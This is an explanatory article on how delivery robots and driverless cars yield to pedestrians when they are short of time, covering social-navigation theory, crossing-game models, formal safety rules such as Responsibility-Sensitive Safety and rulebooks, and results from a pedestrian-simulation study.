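# How Robots and Driverless Vehicles Yield to People When They Are Short of Time

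## What yielding is and where time pressure comes from

Delivery robots and driverless cars work in places where people walk, such as sidewalks, hospital corridors and street crossings. When a machine's path conflicts with a person's, at least one of them has to slow down, turn aside or wait. Waiting delays the machine, and its customer or operator may want it to make up the lost time. Roboticists study how robots should move among people in a field called social navigation. Traffic engineers and lawmakers approach the problem through the older question of who goes first on a road.

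Suppose a sidewalk robot, a small wheeled delivery machine that travels mainly on footpaths, is carrying someone's dinner along a street where a construction fence narrows the sidewalk to 110 centimeters for six meters. A person with a walking frame is coming the other way. The robot is 57 centimeters wide, the width given in the Science Museum Group's catalog entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, and the frame is about 60 centimeters wide, so the two cannot pass each other in the narrow stretch.

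Yielding means changing speed or path so that another party can pass first without having to adjust. Right of way is the legal or customary claim to go first where two paths conflict. Either can easily occur without the other. According to *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, a Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center brief for transport planners with figures from about 2021, pedestrians have the right of way in most US states with rules on sidewalk robots, though some places give the robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian. So the person with the frame probably has the right of way, but the robot yields only if it slows, stops or steers to let them pass first. It can also yield to someone without the right of way, such as a pedestrian who crosses against the light.

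### Clearing the way, stopping in place, going first

The robot in the example can clear the way by waiting outside the gap and off to one side, or by backing out if it has already entered, so that the person can walk through at their own pace. It can stop wherever it is when its sensors detect the person. Or it can go first while the person waits.

A robot yields by clearing the way, not by going first. Stopping in place counts as yielding only if the person has room to get past. A robot that halts inside the gap leaves 53 centimeters beside it, which is not enough here. The person has to back up with the frame, lift it down a curb, or stand and wait.

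Wider sidewalks have a milder form of the same problem. A wheelchair user needs a corridor at least three feet wide, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, and a typical sidewalk robot is about two feet wide. A five-foot sidewalk therefore has just enough room for both, but only if the robot stands at the very edge. If it stops one foot in from the edge, the wheelchair user cannot pass on either side.

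Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* explains that the robot slows down when an object is beside it and stops completely when an object is in front. This is a sensible rule for avoiding collisions, but it does not by itself let anyone through. If the pedestrian is cautious too, both stand still.

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) define a conflict as a short encounter in which a person and a robot would collide if neither acted. They list stopping as one way to prevent a conflict, but they make "proactivity" a separate principle because parties can lose a good deal of time in a deadlock where everyone holds back. Their standard example is several cautious drivers at a four-way intersection. Two pedestrians who dodge to the same side have a related problem. Francis and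 colleagues suggest that one party take the initiative. For instance, a robot could propose that the person enter the elevator first. The robot at the construction fence could similarly reverse visibly out of the gap before the person has to wonder what it will do.

Robots also block people's way for reasons unrelated to an encounter. They stop to load and unload, queue outside busy restaurants, and break down, and damaged pavement can stop a small-wheeled robot on the only passable part of the path. These stops also cause pedestrian delay, the extra time a trip takes because a robot was there. But deadlines don't cause them, so relaxing a deadline would not prevent them. Studying how time pressure affects robots requires excluding these cases, which is often hard to do from a photograph of a blocked curb ramp.

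### Who is in a hurry

Time pressure is any penalty for arriving late or moving slowly. Whenever a robot behaves as if it were short of time, a person or company has introduced that penalty, on purpose or by accident, because robots do not grow impatient.

In the fence example, a person moving at half a meter per second, a plausible pace with a walking frame, needs twelve seconds to get through. A robot at four miles per hour needs a little over three. If the robot waits, the delivery loses about twelve seconds, and if the person waits, the person loses about three. A rule that minimizes total waiting time would therefore send the robot first, and would favor the robot more the slower the person walks. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the person's delay and the delivery's delay should be added together.

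The cost can come from three places, and different people bear it.

A task deadline comes from what or whom the machine is carrying. If the machine is late, the customer may get a cold meal or miss an appointment after a robotaxi ride, and the company also loses money if it refunds a late order. One wait may delay several customers, since the Coco 2, a delivery robot from the US company Coco Robotics, has up to six compartments that open to different people, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). Francis and colleagues describe a more urgent case, taken from a symposium discussion, in which a hospital robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. Getting there matters more than politeness because the patient bears any delay. This is about the strongest argument for letting a machine go first, but it is a poor guide to how much priority a meal delivery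 should get.

An operator's metric is a number by which a company judges its fleet, such as average speed, trips per day or the share of deliveries completed. The company bears the cost of slowness through lost revenue and more expensive deliveries. Serve Robotics, a San Francisco firm that Uber spun off in 2021, told investors in November 2026 that its robots had become 13% faster while completing 99.9% of deliveries (Sanders, 2026, *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*). A fleet gets faster if its robots take better routes, restart sooner after a stop or give people less room, and nobody can tell from the average which of these happened. Some speed gains may even reduce pressure on the sidewalk. Coco Robotics, for example, reports both a cut in delivery times of up to 50% and a move into bike lanes and roads (Robotics 24/7, *Coco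 Robotics launches Coco 2 autonomous robots for urban deliveries*).

The third source is the pedestrian's own hurry. Someone late for a bus bears the consequences of a delay alone, and the machine usually cannot detect that they are in a hurry. Unlike a deadline or a metric, which gives the machine a reason to go first, a pedestrian's hurry is a reason for it to get out of the way. A robot that stops in the middle of the path can be worse for that person than one that keeps rolling along the edge. Some hurried people will squeeze past a stopped machine or step into the road, and that risk should be counted even though the machine did not move.

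### The machines

According to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, most sidewalk robots are 2 to 3.5 feet tall, weigh 50 to 200 pounds empty and carry 20 to 100 pounds of cargo. They mostly travel at 1.5 to 3.5 miles per hour. Starship Technologies says its robots weigh about 80 pounds without cargo and travel at about 4 miles per hour. The museum's Starship robot weighs only 25 kilograms (55 pounds) with its flagpole, so the two weights may be for different versions.

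Robots' top speeds are well above their operating speeds. Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* describes machines that travel at walking speed, while New Atlas reports that the company's third-generation robot has a top speed of 11 miles per hour, 60% faster than the previous generation. The company can therefore change a robot's pace on a given sidewalk, within legal limits. The Coco 2 travels at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and in bike lanes, and slower on sidewalks.

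Indoor delivery robots carry medicines, samples, linen or meals along corridors and in elevators, also at about walking pace. The smaller ones weigh tens of kilograms, and a hospital machine with a loaded cart can weigh several times that. One model, Moxi, makes deliveries for clinical staff in more than 25 US hospital facilities, according to Kataria (2026) in *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*. Serve bought Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, in January 2026.

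A robotaxi is a passenger car that carries paying riders without a human driver. It weighs around two metric tons and moves at the speed of the traffic around it. At 25 miles per hour, it has roughly two thousand times the kinetic energy of an 80-pound sidewalk robot at 4 miles per hour. It can kill someone if it fails to yield, whereas a sidewalk robot will mostly delay, startle or trip people, though a fall can be serious for a frail person.

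In all of these machines, a planner, the software that chooses the next movement, determines whether the machine yields. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate where each person will be over the next few seconds, compares the possible movements (carry on, slow down, stop, steer around) and picks one. It repeats this at least many times a minute. Francis and colleagues describe safety, comfort, politeness and other aims as extra objectives that the robot pursues alongside reaching its goal, with weights that depend on the context. Time pressure can enter the planner as a penalty on delay or a preferred speed. It can also arise earlier, from a dispatcher's schedule that leaves no slack.

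Time pressure can also come from a person. A remote operator may watch a machine, give it guidance or drive it. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center describes the usual arrangement for sidewalk robots as a live video link through which the operator takes over when the software cannot resolve a situation. The robot waits until somebody responds, and a pedestrian in front of it may wait too. Human involvement has been falling. Coco relied on remote human drivers before its newest model, which drives itself. Starship's safety page mentions constant monitoring by a remote assistant, but Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) describes robots that cross roads without active human supervision. Whether a person or software was driving matters when explaining a failure, because a remote driver who pushes through a gap may be hurrying to get to the next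 robot in the queue, while a planner that does the same is following a setting.

Starship had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries in April 2026. Serve Robotics (2026) had deployed more than 2,000 by August, but an average of only 792 machines, including indoor ones, made deliveries each day that spring. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

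King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that Starship is leaving US college campuses and moving the 1,200 robots it had there to cities. Campuses tend to have good paths and a young population, while city sidewalks have more clutter and more people who use walking frames.

### Why some pedestrians are the hard cases

Two able-bodied adults on a sidewalk settle most conflicts by moving half a step to the side without noticing. They do the same for robots, so a robot that yields badly can look competent for weeks.

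The arrangement fails when a person can't take the half step or doesn't know it is needed. A person with a walking frame moves slowly and cannot easily step backward or off a curb. A wheelchair user needs extra width to turn. A small child hasn't learned the conventions adults rely on and may run toward the robot or stop in front of it. Someone reading a phone is able to move but hasn't seen the robot.

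Blind pedestrians may have no warning. Most state rules require lights that people can see from hundreds of feet away, but the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found that most of the legislation it reviewed did not include sound warnings. The center's brief also contrasts sidewalks, where the public is untrained, with warehouses, where automated vehicles work among trained staff and under specific standards for slowing and stopping.

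These pedestrians' movements are also hard for the planner to predict, because its training data may include few people like them. The brief warns that such gaps could lead robots to fail to yield to children and other underrepresented groups. It bases this warning on known failures of face recognition and pedestrian detection, and offers no measurements from delivery robots. A person in a wheelchair can't tell why a robot didn't yield. The robot may have failed to recognize the person, which is a perception fault that would exist even without time pressure, or it may have recognized the person and squeezed past anyway, possibly because it was short of time.

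### What counts as evidence

Each kind of evidence on these questions has its own weakness. Theory can show what follows from a rule, but not that any company uses the rule. Researchers can rerun a simulated encounter thousands of times, but the simulated pedestrians behave only as the programmers assumed. Experiments involve real people, but the participants are seldom frail and usually know they will be kept safe. Field observers see unstaged encounters but not the robot's settings, so they can rarely tell whether hurry caused what they saw. Incident reports document real harm, but they don't count the encounters that went well, and they leave out most near misses, in which only a late or sharp movement avoided a collision. Companies have the settings and the mileage, but they choose what to publish. Laws and standards specify what a machine must do, but someone still has to check that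 it complies.

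## Theory of who goes first and how the rule is written

The most cautious rule for a robot is to move only where nobody could be by the time it arrives. This rule doesn't delay the robot on an empty sidewalk, but in a crowd it can keep the robot standing until the crowd has gone, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every path forward as unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or takes unnecessary detours. Such planners predict each person's path separately and add a margin for error that grows the further ahead they look. Suppose five people walk abreast toward a robot, with two meters of clear space between neighbors, and each may drift sideways by up to half a meter per second. One second ahead, at least one meter of each gap will still be clear, which is enough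 for a robot 57 centimeters wide, but two seconds ahead, every gap may have closed completely.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction alone would not keep robots from freezing in crowds. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone was about to walk, it would find no gap between people moving shoulder to shoulder, so the robot would go around the whole group although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to keep out of people's way hit a wall. People get through crowds because each of them adjusts a little to the others, which these planners do not model. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing, but also argues that perfectly predicting each person's movement would not remove the problem.

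Trautman's alternative predicts the paths of the robot and the people around it jointly, so that the predicted paths bend around one another. The robot then follows the path predicted for it. Trautman compared this planner with others in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at busy times. With nearly one person per square meter, the best version did about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used method that only reacts to nearby obstacles stopped being adequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

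This is good evidence that ignoring people's responses makes a robot less safe as well as slower. But a robot that enters a gap because people will probably widen it is not yielding, since the crowd has to adjust. Most people in a college dining hall can step aside, but a planner that relies on this may be wrong about a person with a walking frame, who most needs the space.

Most research on social navigation does not ask who should give up time. In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) list four properties of a socially aware robot. The first three concern safety, comfort and showing where the robot intends to go. The fourth is that the robot resolves conflicts in a social manner, if necessary at the expense of its own task. They found that most existing work deals only with the first three.

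### The crossing game

A robot that always yields can also lose time because people learn that they can step in front of it whenever they like. Some researchers call this freezing too, but better prediction doesn't help, because the prediction that the next person will step out may already be correct.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes the problem as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians and drivers play a version of this game at crosswalks. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. They can count on a law-abiding driverless car to stop if it has room to brake, so they can cross as they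 please, and the car moves slowly through busy districts.

A constructed example shows how sure a pedestrian needs to be that a vehicle will yield. Crossing safely now is worth 10 points, a collision is worth −1,000, and waiting is worth zero. The vehicle yields with probability *q*, and if it doesn't yield, it hits anyone who has stepped out. Stepping out is then worth 10*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. It is worth −40.5 points with human drivers who yield 95% of the time, and 9.9 points, nearly the full value of crossing, with a driverless car that yields 99.99% of the time.

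The threshold also depends on the pedestrian. Crossing now might be worth 50 points to someone late for a bus, which lowers the threshold to about 95.2%. A frail person might lose 5,000 points in a collision, which raises the threshold to 99.8%. Hurried people will therefore be the first to exploit a yielding vehicle, while frail people need the most evidence that it will yield before they can rely on it.

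*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which pedestrians hesitate in front of a human driver and cross more boldly in front of a driverless car. Both results require pedestrians to know which cars are driverless. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledges that people in mixed traffic may wait because they can't tell who or what is driving. In the constructed example, suppose human drivers yield 95% of the time, driverless cars always yield, and the two look alike. Crossing is then worth the risk only once about four cars in five are driverless. This uncertainty doesn't protect sidewalk robots, because everyone can see that they are robots.

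*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) uses a model called Sequential Chicken to study whether a vehicle should sometimes refuse to yield. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is much worse for both. If the vehicle is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, their choices lead to one of four new positions: (*y*−1, *x*−1), (*y*−1, *x*−2), (*y*−2, *x*−1) or (*y*−2, *x*−2). The solution works backward from the collision point, finding for each position the pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own.

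When a vehicle and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategies for both always include some chance of a collision. If the vehicle were certain to give way at the last moment, the pedestrian would never have a reason to yield.

In a one-turn version, suppose that giving way loses one second and a collision is as bad for each side as losing 100 seconds. Going and giving way are equally good when each side goes 1% of the time, because going then has an expected loss of one second. Both sides go at once in one encounter in 10,000, so a fleet with 200,000 such encounters a day would have about 20 collisions daily.

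In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call it unethical to program a vehicle to provoke crashes. They point out that smaller penalties, such as sounding a horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close, would also satisfy the equations if the vehicle imposed them more often. In the crossing example, suppose that when the vehicle refuses to yield, the pedestrian gets a fright and loses 20 points, instead of being hit and losing 1,000. The pedestrian then gains by stepping out unless the vehicle refuses at least one time in three, so a milder threat means frightening many more people. Camara and Fox find almost no precedent for civilian machines that deliberately harm members of the public, and warn that the law might treat a death from such a program as premeditated.

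The model has now controlled a real vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small one-passenger vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and the volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. Whenever the vehicle and the volunteer were on course to meet, the software chose full or half speed at random twice a second, with odds from the model. A passenger could cut the power by letting go of a handle.

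The volunteers eventually passed first in 57% of the recorded points of conflict. The probability that they had given way rose from about zero at four meters to nearly one near the collision point, close to the predicted curve. But the curve fitted best when the model treated a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay, whereas the vehicle's own software used 100 seconds. Three seconds is unrealistically low for a real collision. However, the volunteers knew that the passenger would stop the vehicle, and the model counts an uncomfortably close approach as a collision. Camara and Fox report that in virtual reality, where the simulated car could hit people, participants behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth almost any delay. The experiment with the real vehicle therefore supports the predicted pattern of giving way, but it doesn't show how strong a threat would make pedestrians yield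 on a street.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The three volunteers involved said afterward that they had been testing the passenger deliberately and would have been less aggressive without the handle. The sample is small, but their behavior matches what the crossing game predicts when something is certain to stop the vehicle.

### People whom a threat cannot move

A threat works only if a person notices it and can still respond. It has no effect on a toddler, someone absorbed in a phone, or a blind pedestrian who can't tell that the vehicle is edging forward. Even attentive adults can't learn very small odds from experience. If a collision is as bad as a million seconds of delay, the vehicle in the one-turn game must refuse to yield once in a million encounters. A person who met such vehicles ten times a day would see a refusal about once in 270 years.

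A further problem for slow people is that they must rely on a car to brake for them from farther away. Camara and Fox define a trust zone as the range of distances at which a vehicle can still brake for a pedestrian but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way. A car two meters wide, traveling at 25 miles per hour on dry pavement, can stop in about 15 meters if it responds in half a second. An adult walking at 1.4 meters per second crosses the car's width in 1.4 seconds, while the car covers 16 meters, so the trust zone is only about one meter long. Someone with a walking frame, moving at half a meter per second, needs four seconds, and the car covers 45 meters in that time. For 30 of those meters, this person's safety depends on the car, because a threat can't make them walk faster.

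Sequential Chicken currently gives every pedestrian the same preferences, which Camara and Fox list as a limitation. They suggest that vehicles could estimate preferences from visible features, but note that treating people differently by age or gender may conflict with equality law. Mistaking a frail adult for a confident one would also be worse than the reverse, because the vehicle would threaten someone who can't respond rather than lose a few seconds.

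Signaling earlier is one way to keep vehicles moving without threats, and Fox and colleagues suggest other forms of signaling to reduce the chance of a collision. A robot can also signal with its path. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives a robot a number *z*, called its opinion, that is positive for passing on the left and negative for passing on the right. A second number *u*, its attention, grows as a person approaches. With no bias toward either side and a person coming straight on, the opinion changes at the rate −*dz* + *u* tanh(*αz*), where *d* and *α* are fixed settings. While *u* is below *d/α*, the opinion returns to zero and the robot keeps straight. Above that value, zero becomes unstable, so any small deviation from it grows and the robot soon turns to one side.

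The proof covers a person who walks straight at the robot and never reacts, such as someone looking at a phone. But the method assumes open space and a constant speed, so it can't help at the construction fence from the earlier example, where there is no room on either side. It also has a setting for how far the robot turns from its direct route. Wider turns make passing more reliable but take longer, so an operator in a hurry would be tempted to lower the setting.

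*SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) describes another family of planners, in which the robot and the other party share responsibility for moving apart. Suppose avoiding a collision takes 60 centimeters of sideways movement, and the planner assumes each party will move 30. If the other party is using a walking frame beside a wall, the robot has to move all 60, so the equal split leaves them 30 centimeters short. SHINE's own planner uses a neural network trained on recordings of real pedestrians to choose whether to pass first, let others pass, or go left or right. That may make the robot's choices more familiar, but what people commonly do is a poor guide to the needs of someone who can't move aside.

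Millard-Ball describes two ways cities could change the street instead. They could remove crosswalks, put up fences and penalize jaywalking to keep traffic moving, or they could make streets more pedestrian-oriented and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of commercial districts. Fences would save time for vehicles by making pedestrians walk farther. A 100-meter detour takes 71 seconds at 1.4 meters per second and 200 seconds at half a meter per second. Companies can also change how assertively their vehicles drive, as Waymo has done with its robotaxis.

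### Adding up the costs

Engineers have to turn any of these ideas into a calculation that a planner can repeat many times a minute. The most common method is probably to multiply delay, discomfort and risk by chosen weights and add them into a single score. Game models can do much the same. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, finds a trend toward combining game theory with machine learning. It also cites many studies in which reciprocity, altruism and negotiation made driving at intersections without signals more robust and closer to what people expect. Altruism usually enters the calculation as a weight on somebody else's loss.

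The choice at the construction fence can be written as a weighted penalty. If the robot waits, it loses 12 seconds. If it goes first, the person loses 6 seconds, three while the robot passes and three to get the frame moving again, and there is a probability *p* that the robot touches them. The company gives each second of the robot's time a weight of 1, each second of the person's time a weight of 2, and contact a penalty of 10,000 multiplied by *p*. The total penalty is therefore 12 for waiting and 12 + 10,000*p* for going first. If *p* is above zero, the robot waits because waiting has the lower penalty.

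When the delivery runs late, the software triples the weight on the robot's time. Waiting now scores 36, while going first still scores 12 + 10,000*p*, so the robot goes first whenever *p* is below 24/10,000, or 0.0024. The penalty for contact hasn't changed, but the robot will now go first to save 12 seconds even when the chance of touching the person is nearly 1 in 400.

A slower pedestrian has a similar effect. If the person needs 24 seconds to get through the gap, waiting scores 24 even when the delivery is on time, and the robot goes first whenever *p* is below 0.0012. The calculation treats a second lost because the robot is late the same as a second lost because the person is slow.

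Weighted costs have the advantage of always producing an answer and letting an urgent need outweigh a small inconvenience. A hospital robot carrying an emergency drug probably should go ahead of a visitor who would lose two seconds. But the same calculation could also put a robot delivering a late pizza ahead of that visitor, because only the chosen numbers distinguish the two cases.

### Setting limits

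A hard constraint rules out some options before the planner weighs the rest. If the company forbids any movement with a contact probability above 0.001, the late robot can no longer go first when that probability is 0.002. It can still go first at 0.0005, and the person still loses six seconds. The constraint limits how much danger lateness can justify, but the planner can still make the person wait to save the robot time.

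Constraints can also rule out every option the planner has. In a dense crowd, every movement may exceed the limit, and perhaps standing still does too, because somebody could walk into the robot. Engineers therefore have to specify a fallback, which is usually to stop. The freezing robot problem arises largely from combining a strict constraint with pessimistic predictions of how people will move.

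Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a well-known set of limits for driverless cars from Mobileye, a driving-technology company. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted an interpretation of this duty that was precise enough for proofs but would still let a car make progress.

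Their simplest case is one car following another. If both travel at speed *v*, the smallest safe gap is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

where *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will brake afterward, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. Take a speed of 10 meters per second, a response time of half a second, and values of 2 and 4 meters per second squared for *a* and *b*. If the front car never brakes harder than 5, the gap is 10.4 meters. If it might brake at 8, the gap is 14.1 meters, and if it might stop instantly, 20.4. The proof guarantees no collision as long as the assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because very cautious ones would prevent a normal flow of traffic. That would also stop a company from gaining time by assuming that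 everyone ahead brakes gently.

The model is based on five common-sense rules, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken." For example, a car with a green light may not drive into someone who is still crossing. Applied to time pressure, the rule means that being late doesn't give a vehicle the right to go first, and that even a vehicle with right-of-way may not force its way through when others fail to yield.

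Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model is not a general instruction to yield, however. They reject an interpretation of care under which a car changing lanes must never affect anyone else, because such a car would block traffic. Yielding requires nearly that, since the other party shouldn't have to adjust. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) states this point as a sixth rule, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap. The same paper omits two of the original five rules, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents, as too vague to formalize. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and each society decides where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

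The principle also doesn't settle who has the right of way in the first place. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) criticizes the model for not defining right of way or specifying when it passes from one party to another. The paper suggests that, without a clearer rule, most drivers leave a disputed space to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. On a sidewalk, that custom would favor a robot over nearly anyone using a walking frame. Where statutes require yielding to pedestrians, they can settle who has the right of way.

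*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that engineers have to translate informal principles into mathematical conditions for each driving scenario. The safety proof assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly, but a robot cannot count on a small child on a sidewalk to do the same.

### Ranking the rules

Ordered rules remove bargaining by ranking requirements, so that a lower one counts only when the options meet the higher ones equally well. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal version for driverless cars, developed at nuTonomy, then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

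In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly the outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be how long the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy that the car transfers to their bodies. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranking one. When every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares outcomes on the highest-ranking rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

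At the construction fence, the top rule could measure any delay or contact that the robot causes the person, and a lower rule could measure the robot's own delay. Waiting scores zero on the top rule and going first scores at least 6, so the robot waits. It would still wait if the company multiplied the value of the robot's time by 3 or by 300, because the planner decides using the top rule alone.

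This protection applies only if someone has ranked the person's passage above the robot's progress. In their example for a driverless taxi, Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and leave the order of everything else open for discussion. A six-second delay is not clearly a safety issue, so a company could truthfully say that its robots put safety first while they routinely make people with walking frames wait. Rulebooks also allow weighted sums between rules of equal rank, so if the person's delay and the robot's delay share a rank, tripling a weight has the same effect as before.

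A strict ranking can have unpleasant results even when it works as intended. In one planning test, Censi and colleagues had two vehicles appear suddenly about 12 meters ahead of a car traveling at 9.5 meters per second, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding fault ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say this ranking expresses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It reduces the car's blame but makes the collision harder, and it sets no limit on how much harder.

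For sidewalk robots, getting stuck is the more common problem. Suppose the person at the fence stops in the gap to take a phone call. Waiting still doesn't violate the top rule, so the robot waits for the whole call. If the person is waiting for the robot to go first, neither of them moves. Simulations that compare yielding strategies can estimate how often this would happen, but ranking the rules does not by itself get the robot moving again.

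Censi and colleagues handle a similar case with a rule against being blocked. In their example, a stationary vehicle obstructs the lane, and the car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary. The rule against blockage ranks above the rules on clearance and lane keeping, so stopping is the worst choice. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary, and with the reverse order it passes close to the obstacle. Ranking the blockage rule this high is sensible when the obstacle is a parked car, but ranking it above a person's passage would let the robot push past them. The robot could instead call a remote operator after a set time, but a company with late deliveries has a reason to choose a short one.

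Ordered rules are also sensitive to thresholds. Under a strict ranking, delaying a pedestrian by a tenth of a second outweighs delaying the robot by ten minutes, which few people would want. An engineer might therefore set the planner to ignore pedestrian delays of less than one second. But then the robot goes first if the estimated delay is 0.9 seconds and waits if it is 1.1 seconds, and sensor error can easily be larger than that difference.

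The car breaks the rulebook's clearance rule only when it comes closer to an obstacle than a set distance, and any larger gap fully satisfies the rule. Censi and colleagues suggest learning that distance from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture while the higher-priority safety rules stay fixed. If the drivers in the data were usually in a hurry, the car will learn the gaps that hurried drivers leave.

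## Simulations and model tests

In a simulation, researchers can replay the same encounter with a different yielding strategy, or keep the strategy and change the person, which they can't do on a real sidewalk. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did both to test whether the strategy that works best around one group of pedestrians still works best around another, including when the second group differs only in being in a hurry.

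### Building the pedestrians

Tan and colleagues started with 600 synthetic personas, which are invented records of people that include their patience, attitude to risk, mobility and time pressure. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, used each record to choose whether that person would continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or take a detour in eight kinds of encounter with a robot. It also rated the person's urgency, trust in robots, willingness to wait and preferred clearance on five-level scales.

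A fixed formula turned these answers into seven settings for a simulated walker. The settings include a preferred speed between 0.6 and 1.8 meters per second, a clearance between 0.3 and 1.2 meters, and a reaction delay of up to 1.2 seconds. Personas with mobility limitations also have a speed cap. A walker slows down or sidesteps when its path and the robot's would bring them too close within four seconds.

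The robot used one of three strategies. With late avoidance, it planned two seconds ahead and changed course only when a collision was close. With early yielding, it looked 4.5 seconds ahead, pulled over to a clear spot and waited while the person crossed the space they both needed. With mutual adjustment, it used optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a method in which each party makes part of the change needed to avoid the other. Only early yielding is meant to let the person pass without adjusting.

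The 312 encounters covered two-way sidewalks, head-on meetings, crossings, bottlenecks and obstructions, in spaces 1.8 to 4.2 meters wide. Running each one with eight groups of walkers and three strategies took 7,488 robot runs, and another 2,496 runs without a robot provided a baseline.

### What early yielding cost

Pedestrian delay in this study is the difference between two runs of the same encounter:

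Δ*T* = *T*(with robot) − *T*(without robot)

Tan and colleagues reported both the mean delay and the worst-tenth delay, which is the mean of the largest tenth of the delays. Suppose a robot passes 20 people, and 18 lose no time, one loses 6 seconds and one loses 10. The mean delay is 0.8 seconds, but the worst-tenth delay is 8 seconds. The worst-tenth delay matters more for slow or frail people if the same few people are delayed repeatedly.

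| Outcome | Late avoidance | Early yielding | Mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot touched a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot hit the environment | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Robot ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Robot travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-tenth pedestrian delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

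Early yielding saved pedestrians an average of only 0.19 seconds compared with late avoidance. Early yielding also had the most timeouts, and the robot touched pedestrians at least twice as often as it did with either of the other strategies. Mutual adjustment caused the least delay, but in 7.1% of runs the robot hit something other than a person.

A likely reason is that the robot has to move among people to pull over, and it still takes up space once it has done so. The simulated robot is 70 centimeters wide, so in a 1.8-meter passage it leaves at most 1.1 meters for everyone else. In steady two-way traffic, another person may always be in the disputed area, so the robot keeps waiting, much like the freezing robots described earlier. This explanation is based on how the strategy works, not on an analysis of individual failures.

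The robot took 5.5 seconds longer with early yielding than with late avoidance, but part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts every failed run as the full 45 seconds allowed. Without the failed runs, the averages are about 24.6 and 20.5 seconds, a gap of roughly four seconds.

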